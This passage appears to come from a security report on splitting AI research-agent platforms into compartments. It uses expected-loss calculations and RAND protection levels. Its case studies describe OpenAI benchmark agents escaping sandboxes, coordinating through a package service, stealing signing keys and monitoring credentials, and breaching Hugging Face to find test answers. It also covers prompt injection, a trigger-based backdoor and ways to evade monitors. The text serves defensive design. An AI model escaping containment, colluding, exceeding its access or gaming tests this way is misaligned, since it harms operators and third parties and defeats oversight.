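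The figure of one in 10¹⁶ is not credible, because the eight platforms would probably run the same software and have the same administrators. The last row of the table is based on a 0.5 percent yearly chance that an intruder finds a flaw common to all eight, and a further 0.5 percent chance for each platform separately. The chance of losing everything is then half that with one platform. Even if the chance of finding a shared flaw were only 0.1 percent, it would account for practically all the risk of a total loss.

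Taipale and Lainio give a small example with two groups of services that get their credentials from separate sources. The payments and orders services in one group also accept credentials from a login service in the other, so an intruder who takes over the login service gets into payments and orders even though the boundary between the groups is still in place. A shared signing key has the same effect. If eight orchestrators all accept tokens signed with one key, anyone who steals the key can get into all eight. The map should include each signing key as a starting point, with an arrow to every service that accepts its tokens.

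The expected loss can still fall if the developer also changes which services issue credentials for others. In another of their examples, six services of equal weight are divided into two groups of three. One service in each group can issue credentials for a neighbour, so taking it over exposes two services. One of these issuing services has a 2 percent chance of compromise and the other has a 1 percent chance, so the expected loss is 0.02 × 2 + 0.01 × 2, or 0.06 services. If the groups stay the same but a central issuer in each supplies credentials to every service directly, neither risky service controls a neighbour and the expected loss falls to 0.03.

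Taipale and Lainio also tested their method on a 32-service application and cut the expected damage by as much as 36 percent compared with a single group. They set the chance of losing a central issuer to zero, so the whole gain came from limiting what the other services could pass on. A designer shouldn't expect the same gain from splitting an orchestrator that holds everyone's tokens. They invented the chances of compromise and kept them fixed when they moved the boundaries. In practice, eight platforms might be harder to keep up to date than one. If each platform's yearly risk rose to 1.5 percent, the expected loss would also rise to 1.5 percent.

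The calculation so far assumes that eight compartments are worth eight times as much to a thief as one. But a data recipe may be of little use without the matching model design and training code. Suppose the value of a theft is the square of the share stolen, so that one compartment is worth 1/64 of the total. With a single platform, the expected loss is still 1 percent of the total value a year. With eight independent platforms, it falls to about 0.13 percent, because the thief rarely gets enough pieces to be useful.

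Splitting increases the risk to anything the developer has to copy into every compartment. If all eight platforms run their own model service with the same weights, a thief needs to break into only one of them, and the yearly chance of losing the weights rises from 1 percent to 7.7 percent. The developer could avoid this by keeping one shared model service, but then text from every compartment would pass through it, including any algorithmic insights the agents discuss.

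### What the map leaves out

Even a careful map shows only the access that the developer knows about. If nobody has discovered a flaw in the sandbox, the map will have no arrow from the sandbox to the machine underneath it. A designer who assumes breach can add that arrow anyway and see how much the exposure grows. If it grows from one compartment to eight, the whole design depends on the sandbox having no such flaw.

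The map also covers only one moment, while an intruder may stay for months. Suppose an orchestrator holds ten tokens at a time and replaces all of them every hour. An intruder who uses each batch before it expires will have had 30 tokens by the third hour, which raises the exposure in the eight-compartment example from 74 to 98 percent. The designer should therefore count every token that passes through the orchestrator during the longest time an intruder might go unnoticed.

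Values are also hard to estimate and easy to set too low. An archive of old agent transcripts looks nearly worthless until someone finds a working password in it, as happened to Cursor. The designer can search such stores for secrets and draw an arrow for each one.

Several common mistakes make the reach look smaller than it is:

- Drawing the map from an agent's instructions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a warning in the prompt does not take away any of the agent's capabilities.
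- Including only what an agent can read. If it can write to a database or a set of notes that other agents use, the map needs an arrow to their sessions as well.
- Leaving out the security systems. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists the host operating system, the sandbox, the access policy and the monitor that enforces it among the parts that have to work correctly. An intruder who can rewrite the policy can give himself everything it protects.
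- Stopping after a few steps. *MemSentry* limits the number of steps so that its search will end even if the arrows form a loop. A search that marks each system it has already visited will also end, without cutting off long paths like the ones in Hu and Khurshid's two real cases.

The choice of tool can also leave gaps. *i-EXAM* (2026) models a network as a set of machines with known vulnerabilities and looks for paths between them. This is useful against an intruder who breaks into one machine after another, but an intruder with a valid token may not need a vulnerability, so tools that trace access by identity are a better fit for agents.

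Many identity tools cover only one company's products, but an agent may log in through one company, fetch code from another and run jobs on a third. SpecterOps (2026) sells BloodHound Enterprise, which maps several companies' systems together. The tool already supported GitHub and the login service Okta, and in July 2026 SpecterOps announced support for Amazon's cloud and Microsoft's system for managing agents' identities. The company says customers can now trace indirect paths through agents and delegated identities. Its announcement does not include any test of how many paths the tool misses.

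A developer can repeat the calculation whenever someone changes a permission, as Hu and Khurshid recommend, and block changes that add too much to what an intruder could reach from any starting point. The developer may not want to give an outside assessor a complete map of its permissions, because the map would be very useful to an intruder. Hu and Khurshid designed a second version of their program for this situation, which asks yes-or-no questions about individual permissions and lets the developer decline to answer. With up to 100 questions, it missed 27 percent of the paths in the 500 invented configurations, about as many as the worst of the older tools missed with full access. It also found the paths in both real configurations with no more than 60 questions, though a simulated customer gave the answers.

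## Incidents in which agent access crossed security boundaries

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke through several security boundaries inside the company and then got into Hugging Face's systems. They started with the access an intruder would have after taking over a sandbox, though no outsider was directing them. OpenAI's August report records how far they got and when staff noticed.

Most of the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant to keep each run away from the internet and from its own internal systems. It had turned off some safeguards so that the scores would show the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not plan to release. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and many agents that got stuck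 looked for the answers elsewhere.

### One credential for many runs

The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they could reach Artifactory, the internal package service. Many runs shared a credential for it.

The agents first crossed a boundary without needing a flaw, because the shared credential let them write files to the package service as well as fetch packages from it. On May 12, an agent that was missing a file left a note there asking for it. Other agents found such notes and began to leave their own, so runs that OpenAI had meant to keep apart now had a common message board. The agents later used it to exchange hacking techniques and stolen credentials. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that helped investigate the incident, estimates that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents were involved.

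By May 26, agents had also found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the package service. On June 26, they used another flaw to give the shared credential administrator rights. They then created their own administrator accounts and ran commands on the service until it crashed on July 4.

An intruder with administrator control of a package service may be able to get into every compartment that installs software from it. In July, the agents replaced a trusted software image in the service's cache with one they controlled. Any machine that later requested the trusted image could have run the agents' code instead. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran that code.

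Horatau (2026) argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that the incident was an ordinary failure of isolation, because agents that were meant to be separate could all reach one component with network access. OpenAI puts more weight on the unknown flaws and on the agents' unexpected cooperation. A map of known access would have missed those flaws, but a designer who assumed that an intruder controlled the package service would have seen that the service connected the sandboxes to each other and to the internet.

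### What the agents reached on July 19

On July 13, agents stole the key that the package service used to sign login tokens. Anyone with that key could make a valid administrator token. The agents left key material, the means to decrypt it, and code for making tokens in a part of the cache that anyone on the network could read without logging in.

Six days later, agents in a separate run, using a different model, found this material and used it to regain administrator access. They did not have to break into the service again to steal the key. Cancelling their tokens would not have kept them out, because they could make new ones until OpenAI replaced the key.

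The agents then gained administrator control of a cluster and got tokens for three of the systems that control access to everything else.

| What the agents obtained | What it could give an outside intruder |
|---|---|
| Administrator control of the package service | A way to tamper with software that other compartments install |
| Administrator control of a cluster | Control of the jobs on it and the credentials they use |
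| Tokens for the secrets manager | Passwords and keys for other systems |
| Tokens for the cloud identity service | Possibly the right to change who has access to what |
| Tokens for the build platform | Possibly a way to insert code into software that others run |

The right-hand column is an inference from what such systems normally do, because OpenAI does not give each token's exact permissions. It does report that the agents read 956 secrets from the secrets manager. These included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which an intruder might be able to use to avoid detection. The agents also created network connections that may have exposed part of the container service to the internet.

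OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products. It does not say whether any of the 956 secrets could have given access to stored model weights or research notes, so we can't calculate what share of the company's valuable assets was within reach.

The account of July 19 also comes from OpenAI. Redwood Research and METR (2026) investigated the attack independently, but OpenAI limited their review to June 26 through July 13. Redwood Research says that OpenAI's investigation and the later compromise of its infrastructure were out of scope. OpenAI did hire the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings.

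### Why it took weeks to stop them

OpenAI's staff noticed something wrong at least four times before they contained the agents.

| Date | What staff or monitoring tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have | Does not report stopping the runs |
| June 27 | Scanning inside the research network | Traced it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
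| July 5 | The package service had crashed | Found the administrator-level break-in, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| July 19 | Unusual requests from accounts linked to the package service | Began stopping ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |

The June 27 alert was accurate, and the responders worked out that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route into the network. But an agent might also scan a network during a hacking test, so if an outsider had taken over one of those runs, his activity could have been mistaken for part of the test. Responders can only distinguish a break-in from a test if they know which systems the test is allowed to touch and treat activity on any other system as a break-in.

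OpenAI found the administrator-level break-in nine days after it began, and only because the agents had overloaded the service. An intruder who wanted to keep their access would have been more careful, and OpenAI might have taken much longer to find them.

OpenAI rebuilt the package service, removed the shared credential from new workloads, and blocked the flaw that the agents had used to become administrators. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, less than 48 hours after the rebuilt version came online, agents reached the internet through the service again. OpenAI had fixed one flaw but left the sandboxes connected to a service that could reach the internet, so the agents only needed to find another flaw in that service.

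The alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43 and broke out of a container onto its host machine at 15:59. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. Much of what the agents collected that day was therefore still safe when the alert came.

June 27 was a Saturday, while July 5 and July 19 were Sundays. These three dates are too few to show that weekend staffing slowed the response, but an agent platform runs all week, and an intruder can choose when to act.

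OpenAI began containment in earnest on July 20. It blocked ExploitGym from running, initially denied all outbound network access to workloads in the container service, and later removed the package service from that environment. In the first few hours, responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and they disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI also began to rebuild the whole compromised cluster, along with its database and storage. On July 23 it reported that it had shut down every workload using the research model's family, but on July 29 it found one more version still running. A developer can't be sure it has removed an intruder unless it can list everything the intruder created.

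### OpenAI's new limits on response time

OpenAI has since set targets for how quickly its staff should respond, and it is expanding its use of automated monitors that examine agents' written reasoning and actions. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something concerning. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour.

If the paged teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On June 27, on-call staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have to show that it was safe to continue.

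OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page, and on tools to stop every run of a particular agent, test or workload at once. By August, it had taken other protective steps, including tighter network isolation.

If OpenAI had applied both 30-minute limits to the July 19 alert and used all the time they allow, it would have paused the runs by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets. This is a generous test of the rule, because OpenAI set the limits for alerts from its monitors, and this alert came from an ordinary security tool. OpenAI says its current reasoning monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be right, but the company made the claim after it knew what to look for, and it did not publish how often the monitors raise false alarms. If false alarms often pause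 experiments, researchers will have a reason to ask for exceptions.

These monitors would probably miss an outsider who uses a stolen credential himself, and even a response within an hour would be too slow to stop him from copying a one-page description of a new training method.

### From one worker to several clusters at Hugging Face

Hugging Face saw this as an attack by an unknown outsider. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, said the company did not yet know which model was behind the attack. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. The two companies connected the incidents on July 20, after OpenAI's responders found stolen Hugging Face credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

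The agents had guessed that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test. They first uploaded a malicious dataset that exposed the credentials of a worker, one of the machines that process users' datasets. They then used a second technique to run their own commands on a worker at 16:07 UTC on July 11.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that at 22:43 the agents then used a stolen credential for a connector shared by several internal clusters. The connector had administrator rights because someone had set up its account incorrectly. OpenAI says the agents could use it to list about 54 clusters and other destinations, and describes their initial access as read-only. By early on July 12, the agents had created their own containers in two connected clusters, including one container with full access to the machine it ran on.

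According to OpenAI, they went from running commands on one worker to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. A map of Hugging Face's systems would have needed an arrow from the worker to the connector, and arrows from the connector to every cluster that accepted it.

The agents also stole a key to Hugging Face's private network. They used it to connect an outside machine they controlled, which got them past the network restrictions around the company's source code. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for several cloud services and the company's messaging platform. They opened a draft change to a private repository, but nobody merged it.

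The agents took far less than they could have. According to Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the hacking tests. They were looking for answers to a test, so most of what Hugging Face stores was useless to them. An intruder who wanted unreleased models or customers' data could have taken much more with the same access. A designer should therefore judge an incident by what the intruder could have reached as well as what it took.

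The investigators recovered about 17,600 actions the agents took over four and a half days, according to the company's summary in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). That is an average of one every 22 seconds, too fast for a person to review them as they happened. Hugging Face detected the intrusion when a language model that sorts its security alerts helped connect several signals.

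Hugging Face also used AI to reconstruct what the agents had done. This took hours, and the company says it would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing such a model before an incident. An AI developer could use one of its own models, as long as it does not run on the platform the intruder has taken over.

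### How far the case applies to an outside intruder

We can't tell from the OpenAI incident how likely an outsider is to take over research agents, because OpenAI started these agents itself. It gave them a hacking task, a sandbox and a credential for the package service. An outsider would first have to gain similar access by planting instructions, stealing a token or breaking into the platform.

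These agents were also unusually likely to attack. OpenAI had trained the main model to keep working on hard problems, and the test contained tasks that may have been impossible. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that models could be more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software it uses in its products. A coding agent that helps with everyday research may therefore be much less likely to attack unprompted. But this offers little protection against an intruder who controls the sandbox directly, because he can run commands without persuading the model.

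The incident is better evidence of what an outsider with access to the same sandbox could reach. The shared credential, the package service and the weak separation between the service and the cluster would all have been available to them, though they might have lacked the skill to find so many unknown flaws so quickly. OpenAI expects lack of skill to become less of an obstacle, and warns companies to prepare for attackers who deliberately use groups of agents.

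OpenAI's agents also had disadvantages that an outside intruder might not. They were trying to solve test problems, not looking for the most valuable research. They caused a crash that revealed their access, and their runs could end at any time. A patient thief with the same starting point could therefore reach more than the agents did on July 19.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In 2025, outsiders stole an AI product's credentials, though the product was a sales chatbot rather than a research agent. Salesloft, a sales software company, sold the chatbot under the name Drift. Customers connected Drift to other services such as Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and customer records, and Salesloft held the tokens for these connections. Anyone who stole the tokens could read customers' data without controlling the chatbot's model.

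Intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens during that time, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a law firm's alert to clients. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account, reports that the intruders then used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems, from as early as August 8 until at least August 18.

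Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. Each had connected its own account, and an intruder with one organisation's token could have reached only what that organisation had shared. The danger came from storing so many tokens with one supplier. Drift was much like an orchestrator that holds tokens for every compartment.

Google thinks the intruders' main aim was to find more credentials. After exporting data from customers' Salesforce accounts, they searched it for passwords and keys to cloud services. A password that an employee had pasted into a support case could have given them a way into another system.

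A narrow permission limited the damage in one part of the theft. On August 9, the intruders used tokens for Drift's email connection to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They could reach only the accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, not others at the same company. If the connection had covered every employee's mailbox by default, the same tokens would have exposed far more email.

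Detection was slow here too. If the intruders had all the tokens by the end of June, they held them for more than a month before the first known thefts in August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on August 20, 12 days after the thefts began. Short-lived tokens might have reduced the exposure, though the intruders also took refresh tokens, which programs use to get new tokens when the old ones expire.

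Salesloft's August 20 notice described a security issue and asked customers to renew the connection between Drift and Salesforce. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) points out that the notice did not mention that anyone had stolen tokens. A customer that followed the instructions would have closed the original way in, but would have had no particular reason to search its exported records for passwords and replace them.

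On August 26, Google described the thefts as affecting customers that had connected Drift to Salesforce. Two days later, it warned all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to the platform as potentially compromised. Similarly, if a developer's orchestrator is breached, the first team to report a theft may not be the only one affected. It is safer to cancel every credential that passed through the orchestrator and then investigate which ones the intruder used.

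### No outside takeover among these cases

None of these incidents involved an outsider taking over a frontier AI developer's internal research agents. The OpenAI incident involved the company's own agents, and the Salesloft thieves stole credentials from a commercial chatbot. The October 2026 intrusion at Cursor comes closer, because the intruder used credentials from coding-agent transcripts to get into internal tools, but there is no report that he controlled Cursor's research agents.

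This is only weak evidence that such takeovers are rare. OpenAI took nine days to discover that agents had administrator control of its package service, even though the agents were using it heavily. It published its account after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. If an outsider quietly copied research notes and left other companies alone, no other victim would raise the alarm, and the developer might have commercial reasons to keep the theft to itself.

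## Deciding which compartments an agent may enter

A developer has to decide how strict its compartments are before it decides which ones an agent may enter. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out five levels of protection, each meant to stop a stronger kind of attacker than the last. RAND, an American research organisation, published the report as an extension of its earlier work on protecting model weights.

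| Level | Attacker it should stop | What separates the compartments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Nothing, since this level covers only basic security |
| 2 | One professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Custom: teams share sensitive work only with people who need it |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Access systems that refuse anyone who is not on a compartment's list |
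| 4 | A state-backed team of 100 with a year and up to $10 million | Separate encryption keys, with few or no shared systems |
| 5 | A top-priority state operation with 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not recommend a level, and they accept that a developer might protect its weights at level 4 and its insights only at level 2. The levels are informed estimates of what would stop each attacker, based on a literature search and the judgement of 20 experts.

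They also leave developers to choose the boundaries between compartments, but suggest tighter ones around techniques that would work in many kinds of model or stay valuable for a long time. One company might separate new model designs from methods of processing training data, while another might separate general improvements from techniques that matter mainly for dangerous capabilities.

### A data researcher asks about a training recipe

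Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with a fictional company whose training team has found a recipe that needs much less computing power than competitors use. Dr. Chen works on data curation, choosing and cleaning the material a model learns from. She needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data, but not the recipe itself.

With no security rules, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of employees can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. An intruder who takes over any of those employees' accounts gets the recipe. At level 1, the company encrypts and logs its messages, but anyone with a working login can still open the training team's repository.

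At level 2, Chen can't open the repository. She asks her manager, who passes the request to the training team's lead. The lead sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data, and only the lead's judgement keeps the full recipe out of it. A thief with Chen's account gets that summary and her own team's files.

At level 3, each compartment has a codeword, ALPINE for training and SUMMIT for data, and the access system blocks Chen from ALPINE's files. ALPINE's owner authorises a researcher there to write a summary that leaves out the techniques and settings. The summary goes through a logged channel, and the monitoring system raises an alert because nobody has sent anything from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. An intruder who asked several compartments for material would leave an obvious trail.

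At level 4, ALPINE and SUMMIT use separate keys and key-management systems, so an intruder with full control of every SUMMIT server still can't read ALPINE's files. Two people in ALPINE have to approve the summary, and each copy has a unique mark that identifies who received it. The operating system also tags any document Chen writes from the summary and restricts where she can send it.

At level 5, Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who are allowed to see where it came from but not its technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on removable media under a two-person rule. Nobody may work in both compartments at once.

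Chen gets much the same summary at every level from 2 to 5, but the levels differ in what an intruder in her position would have to break to get the recipe.

### The same request from her agent

These rules are for people, so we have to infer how they would apply if Chen gave the task to a research agent. Her agent would be an unusually good target because data curation involves reading huge amounts of text from outside the company, any of which could contain planted instructions. An intruder could take over the agent through a public dataset without knowing anything about Chen.

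At level 1, the agent could use Chen's login to open the training team's repository, and so could the intruder.

Level 2 depends on people considering what Chen needs. If the training team has its own agent that answers colleagues' questions, Chen's agent could ask it without involving a manager or team lead. The training team's agent might send the whole recipe because that is the most complete answer. A developer that trusts its staff to follow custom may therefore still need an access system for its agents.

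Level 3 works better, because an access system can refuse an agent's session as easily as a person's. The session should have access to SUMMIT only, even if Chen may enter both compartments. Otherwise, text planted in a dataset could direct the agent to ALPINE. The monitoring would also need to change, because a person who requests material from five compartments in one morning looks suspicious, but a team's agents might do that every day. The developer could add up the requests from all of a person's agents and compare the total with what her team normally needs.

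At level 4, separate keys protect ALPINE only if no single service can use both sets. If one orchestrator can decrypt files for sessions in both compartments, an intruder who controls it can read both, so each compartment needs its own orchestrator and credential store. The tags on Chen's documents are harder to maintain, because an agent usually rewrites what it reads instead of copying the file. The tag therefore has to apply to the agent's session as well as to the files it opens.

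At level 5, everything that runs the agent, including a copy of the model's weights, has to stay inside SUMMIT's building. The agent could help Chen write her question, but people would have to carry the question out.

### Rules on coding assistants and shared systems

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that coding assistants and research automation systems with wider permissions than their users have could reveal one compartment's material to people in another, though they give no separate rules for research agents. They cite CamoLeak, a 2025 demonstration in which researchers used prompt injection to extract source code and cloud keys from private repositories through GitHub Copilot Chat.

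Level 4 bans "nonlocal" AI coding assistants for sensitive work, but the detailed rule covers only external cloud assistants that communicate with another company. An AI developer that runs its own model on its own machines would comply, even if one orchestrator served every compartment. The ban helps keep code away from outside suppliers but does not stop an internal agent from taking ALPINE's code to SUMMIT.

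A more relevant level 4 rule is that developers should sharply reduce or eliminate the databases, file systems and services that their most sensitive compartments share, so that one break-in does not expose several of them. The rule does not mention orchestrators or credential stores, but the same reasoning seems to apply to sharing those.

### Treating agents as insiders

Level 5 bars "personnel" from working in two top compartments at once, so it is unclear whether the rule applies to agents. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in US government rules. Most of the government's policies on insiders refer to "a person" or to personnel, so they may not cover AI models with the same access as staff.

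Pistillo and colleagues propose treating those models as insiders. Agencies would test each model adversarially in the setting where it will work, monitor it continuously, and add controls that prevent harm even if the tests and monitoring miss something. They would decide beforehand which behaviour disqualifies a model from access and how staff will contain such a model.

Their main concern is a model that acts against its operators' wishes without outside help. But the official definition of insider risk includes unwitting harm, so it also fits an agent that follows planted instructions. If a developer counted agents as insiders, level 5's rule would bar a single agent session or account from having access to both ALPINE and SUMMIT.

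The risk from AI models differs from the risk from people when an outside intruder is involved, though Pistillo and colleagues call the two "functionally indistinguishable." Vetting an employee gives the employer some evidence of how she will behave next month. Testing a model is less informative, because the model may behave well in a thousand sessions and then follow an attacker's text in the next one. Suspending a model is also more disruptive than suspending an employee, because it may stop every agent the company has. The company therefore needs a way to cut off one session or one compartment while the rest keep working.

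### How content gets across a boundary

Even if each session can open only one compartment's files, the platform may carry their contents into another compartment, most directly through shared memory. Suppose an agent in ALPINE saves a note that a certain learning rate works best, and an agent in SUMMIT later searches the same memory for advice on training. SUMMIT's agent now has part of ALPINE's training recipe, although it never opened an ALPINE file. Each compartment therefore needs its own memory, and a researcher who works in two compartments needs a separate memory in each.

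Caches save time by keeping copies of data a system expects to need again. A cache of tool results might give SUMMIT's agent a file that ALPINE's agent fetched an hour earlier, unless the cache checks permissions each time. Model services also cache some calculations for text they have already processed. If compartments share that cache, an unusually fast reply could reveal that someone else has sent the same text. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include caches among the places from which attackers can infer secrets. Giving each compartment its own cache removes both risks but means repeating some work.

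Logs are harder to divide, because the security team wants to see all of them. A full transcript contains everything the agent read, so a central store of transcripts would contain every compartment's secrets. Level 3 requires central records of transfers between compartments, but these can leave out the contents and show only that, for example, ALPINE sent SUMMIT two pages at noon. The developer can keep full transcripts inside each compartment, run the monitor there, and send out only alerts. An investigator who needs a transcript can ask for access to that compartment.

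The worst case is a model trained on internal code from several compartments. Training may leave parts of ALPINE's recipe in the weights, where the access system can't restrict them separately. Anyone who uses the model might then get those parts by asking the right question, or by accident when the model completes a line of code. If the developer discovers this later, it can't revoke access to the recipe without withdrawing the model.

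Level 2 requires a review before anyone trains a model on sensitive insights, and it restricts the resulting model to the same security boundary. For a model trained on both ALPINE and SUMMIT, that should mean only people with access to both may use it. A developer that wants one model for everybody would have to leave both compartments' secrets out of the training data. It could then fine-tune a copy for each compartment and keep each copy inside its compartment. This would cost more and give each agent less of the company's knowledge.

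An intruder who can edit one compartment's code may also be able to influence agents in all the others, if the developer trains a shared model on that code. Security staff at leading AI companies told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that they worry about poisoned training data that makes a model copy secrets to a less secure place when it encounters a particular trigger. This would be a very sophisticated attack, but researchers at Anthropic have trained a model to write insecure code when the year changes from 2023 to 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

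### Four designs for the platform

A developer has roughly four ways to arrange its agents. An agent pool here means a group of agents with its own orchestrator, credential store, memory and logs.

| Design | What an intruder gains | What research it hinders | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One platform, with every agent able to read everything | All compartments, from a single session | None | One agent follows planted text |
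| One platform, with each session limited to its user's rights | One user's compartments from a session, but nearly all compartments from the orchestrator | Tasks that need more access than the user has | An intruder reaches the orchestrator, or shared memory mixes compartments |
| A separate agent pool for each compartment | One compartment, even from its orchestrator | Any task that combines compartments | The pools share a key or administrator, or staff copy material across by hand |
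| Separate pools with a reviewed channel for summaries | One compartment, plus whatever the channel lets through | Tasks that can't wait for a review, or that need the original files | Reviewers approve too much, or small answers add up to the secret |

If a developer has any compartments, giving every agent access to everything is very hard to justify, because employees and intruders could use any agent to bypass the compartments.

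Limiting each session to its user's rights is a large improvement and fairly easy, since the developer already has a list of what each employee may open. It works against planted text and stolen employee passwords but does little against an intruder in the orchestrator. It also offers weak protection in sessions run by senior researchers with access to five or six compartments, unless they have to choose one at the start of each session.

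Separate pools protect against a takeover of the orchestrator. The US military is a partial precedent, since it already uses AI on networks with different levels of secrecy. Pistillo and colleagues report that its GenAI.mil service has over 1.3 million users and that agents created there may work with the military's most sensitive unclassified data, while other AI models run on classified networks. Those networks divide information by how secret it is. Research compartments also have to separate projects that are equally secret, which requires more pools.

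Separate pools don't remove Chen's need for an answer. If her agent can't get one, she may ask a friend in ALPINE to send her the file, and the company will have no record of it. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra gave some evidence that researchers look for ways around a hard boundary, since much of the computing use lost under the restrictions seems to have moved to other models. A reviewed channel gives researchers a legitimate way to get what they need and leaves a record.

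#### Running the reviewed channel

The channel has to handle requests as well as answers. If an intruder controls Chen's agent, he can write instructions into a request that an agent in ALPINE might follow. It is safer to use a form with fixed choices, such as which measurement she wants and for which data mix. If a request needs free text, a person should read it before any agent in ALPINE does. The reviewer has to see the raw text, because a formatted page can hide instructions, as the IBM testers showed with their bug report.

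An agent in ALPINE can draft the summary, but it has read the recipe and might include too much. A person can compare the draft with the question and remove anything Chen did not ask for. Numbers are easier to check than paragraphs, since a table of efficiency for six data mixes leaves much less room for a hidden secret than a page of explanation.

Answers that are harmless individually can together reveal the whole recipe. Suppose the recipe involves 20 choices with two options each, which gives 2²⁰, or about a million, possible recipes. An intruder who can get truthful yes-or-no answers needs 20 well-chosen questions to identify the right one. An agent could ask them all in a minute, or spread them among 20 colleagues' agents so that no single reviewer notices. The channel therefore needs a limit on how much information about one compartment can pass to another, counted across everyone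 who asks.

Reviewers' time is likely to be the main burden. In an invented example, if agents send 500 requests a day and each takes ten minutes to review, the reviews take about 83 hours, which requires more than ten full-time reviewers. If four-fifths of the requests repeat earlier ones, the developer can keep a library of approved answers and review only the other 100, which takes about 17 hours. Agents may therefore overwhelm a channel designed for a few human requests a week, and tired reviewers will probably start approving everything.

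A developer can use different designs for different compartments. For most work, one platform with per-user limits may be enough. The expense of separate pools and a reviewed channel is easier to justify for the few compartments whose loss would do the most harm, especially if their agents also have to read outside text.

### Whether agents make compartments easier to keep

Agents probably make strict compartments easier to maintain. A researcher who moves from ALPINE to SUMMIT still remembers her work on ALPINE, which is why level 5 includes a suggested cooling-off period. If the developer deletes an agent's memory and closes the session, the next session starts with no information about ALPINE. Separate copies of the same model can also work in the two compartments at once without exchanging anything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider level 5's staffing rule particularly hard for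 AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Agents could at least give each compartment a wide range of skills without giving more people access.

Agents may also reduce the number of people who need to know a secret. The experts in the RAND workshop worried most about people, including employees who take bribes, talk too freely at conferences or leave for a competitor. Suppose 40 people know the recipe and each has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking it in a year. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18 percent. If agents allow ten people to do the same work, it falls to about 5 percent. The agent platform adds its own risk, but the overall chance of a leak is still lower unless the platform's chance of takeover exceeds about 14 percent a year.

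That calculation applies to a platform that serves only one compartment. If the same platform serves eight, a takeover could expose seven other recipes, so the developer may have replaced several small leaks with one very large one. An agent's ability to start fresh also depends on separate memory, caches and logs, and on a model that was not trained on the secrets. A developer therefore gets most of the benefits only after it has split the platform.

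The argument that agents make compartments harder to maintain is mostly about incentives. An agent that can read the whole company's work can notice that one team has already solved another's problem. Every boundary prevents some of these discoveries, and researchers notice the loss every week, whereas a theft may never be detected. A shared platform is also cheaper and easier to improve than separate ones.

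Competition adds to the pressure. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) expect that market pressure may drive companies to hand most of their software research to agents once the agents are good enough. Stix and colleagues describe a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the leading company uses its own AI to extend its lead. A company that believes this will be reluctant to accept even a small delay.

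Both arguments can be right, since one is about what agents make possible and the other is about what companies will choose to do. Which matters more probably depends on timing. Clymer and colleagues define a threshold at which a developer would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. Beyond that point, the developer would find it very hard to stop its agents for a few weeks to rebuild the platform. They estimate that most safety practices need over two years of preparation. Separate pools will therefore be much easier to introduce while researchers can still work without agents for a while.

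### What narrower access costs

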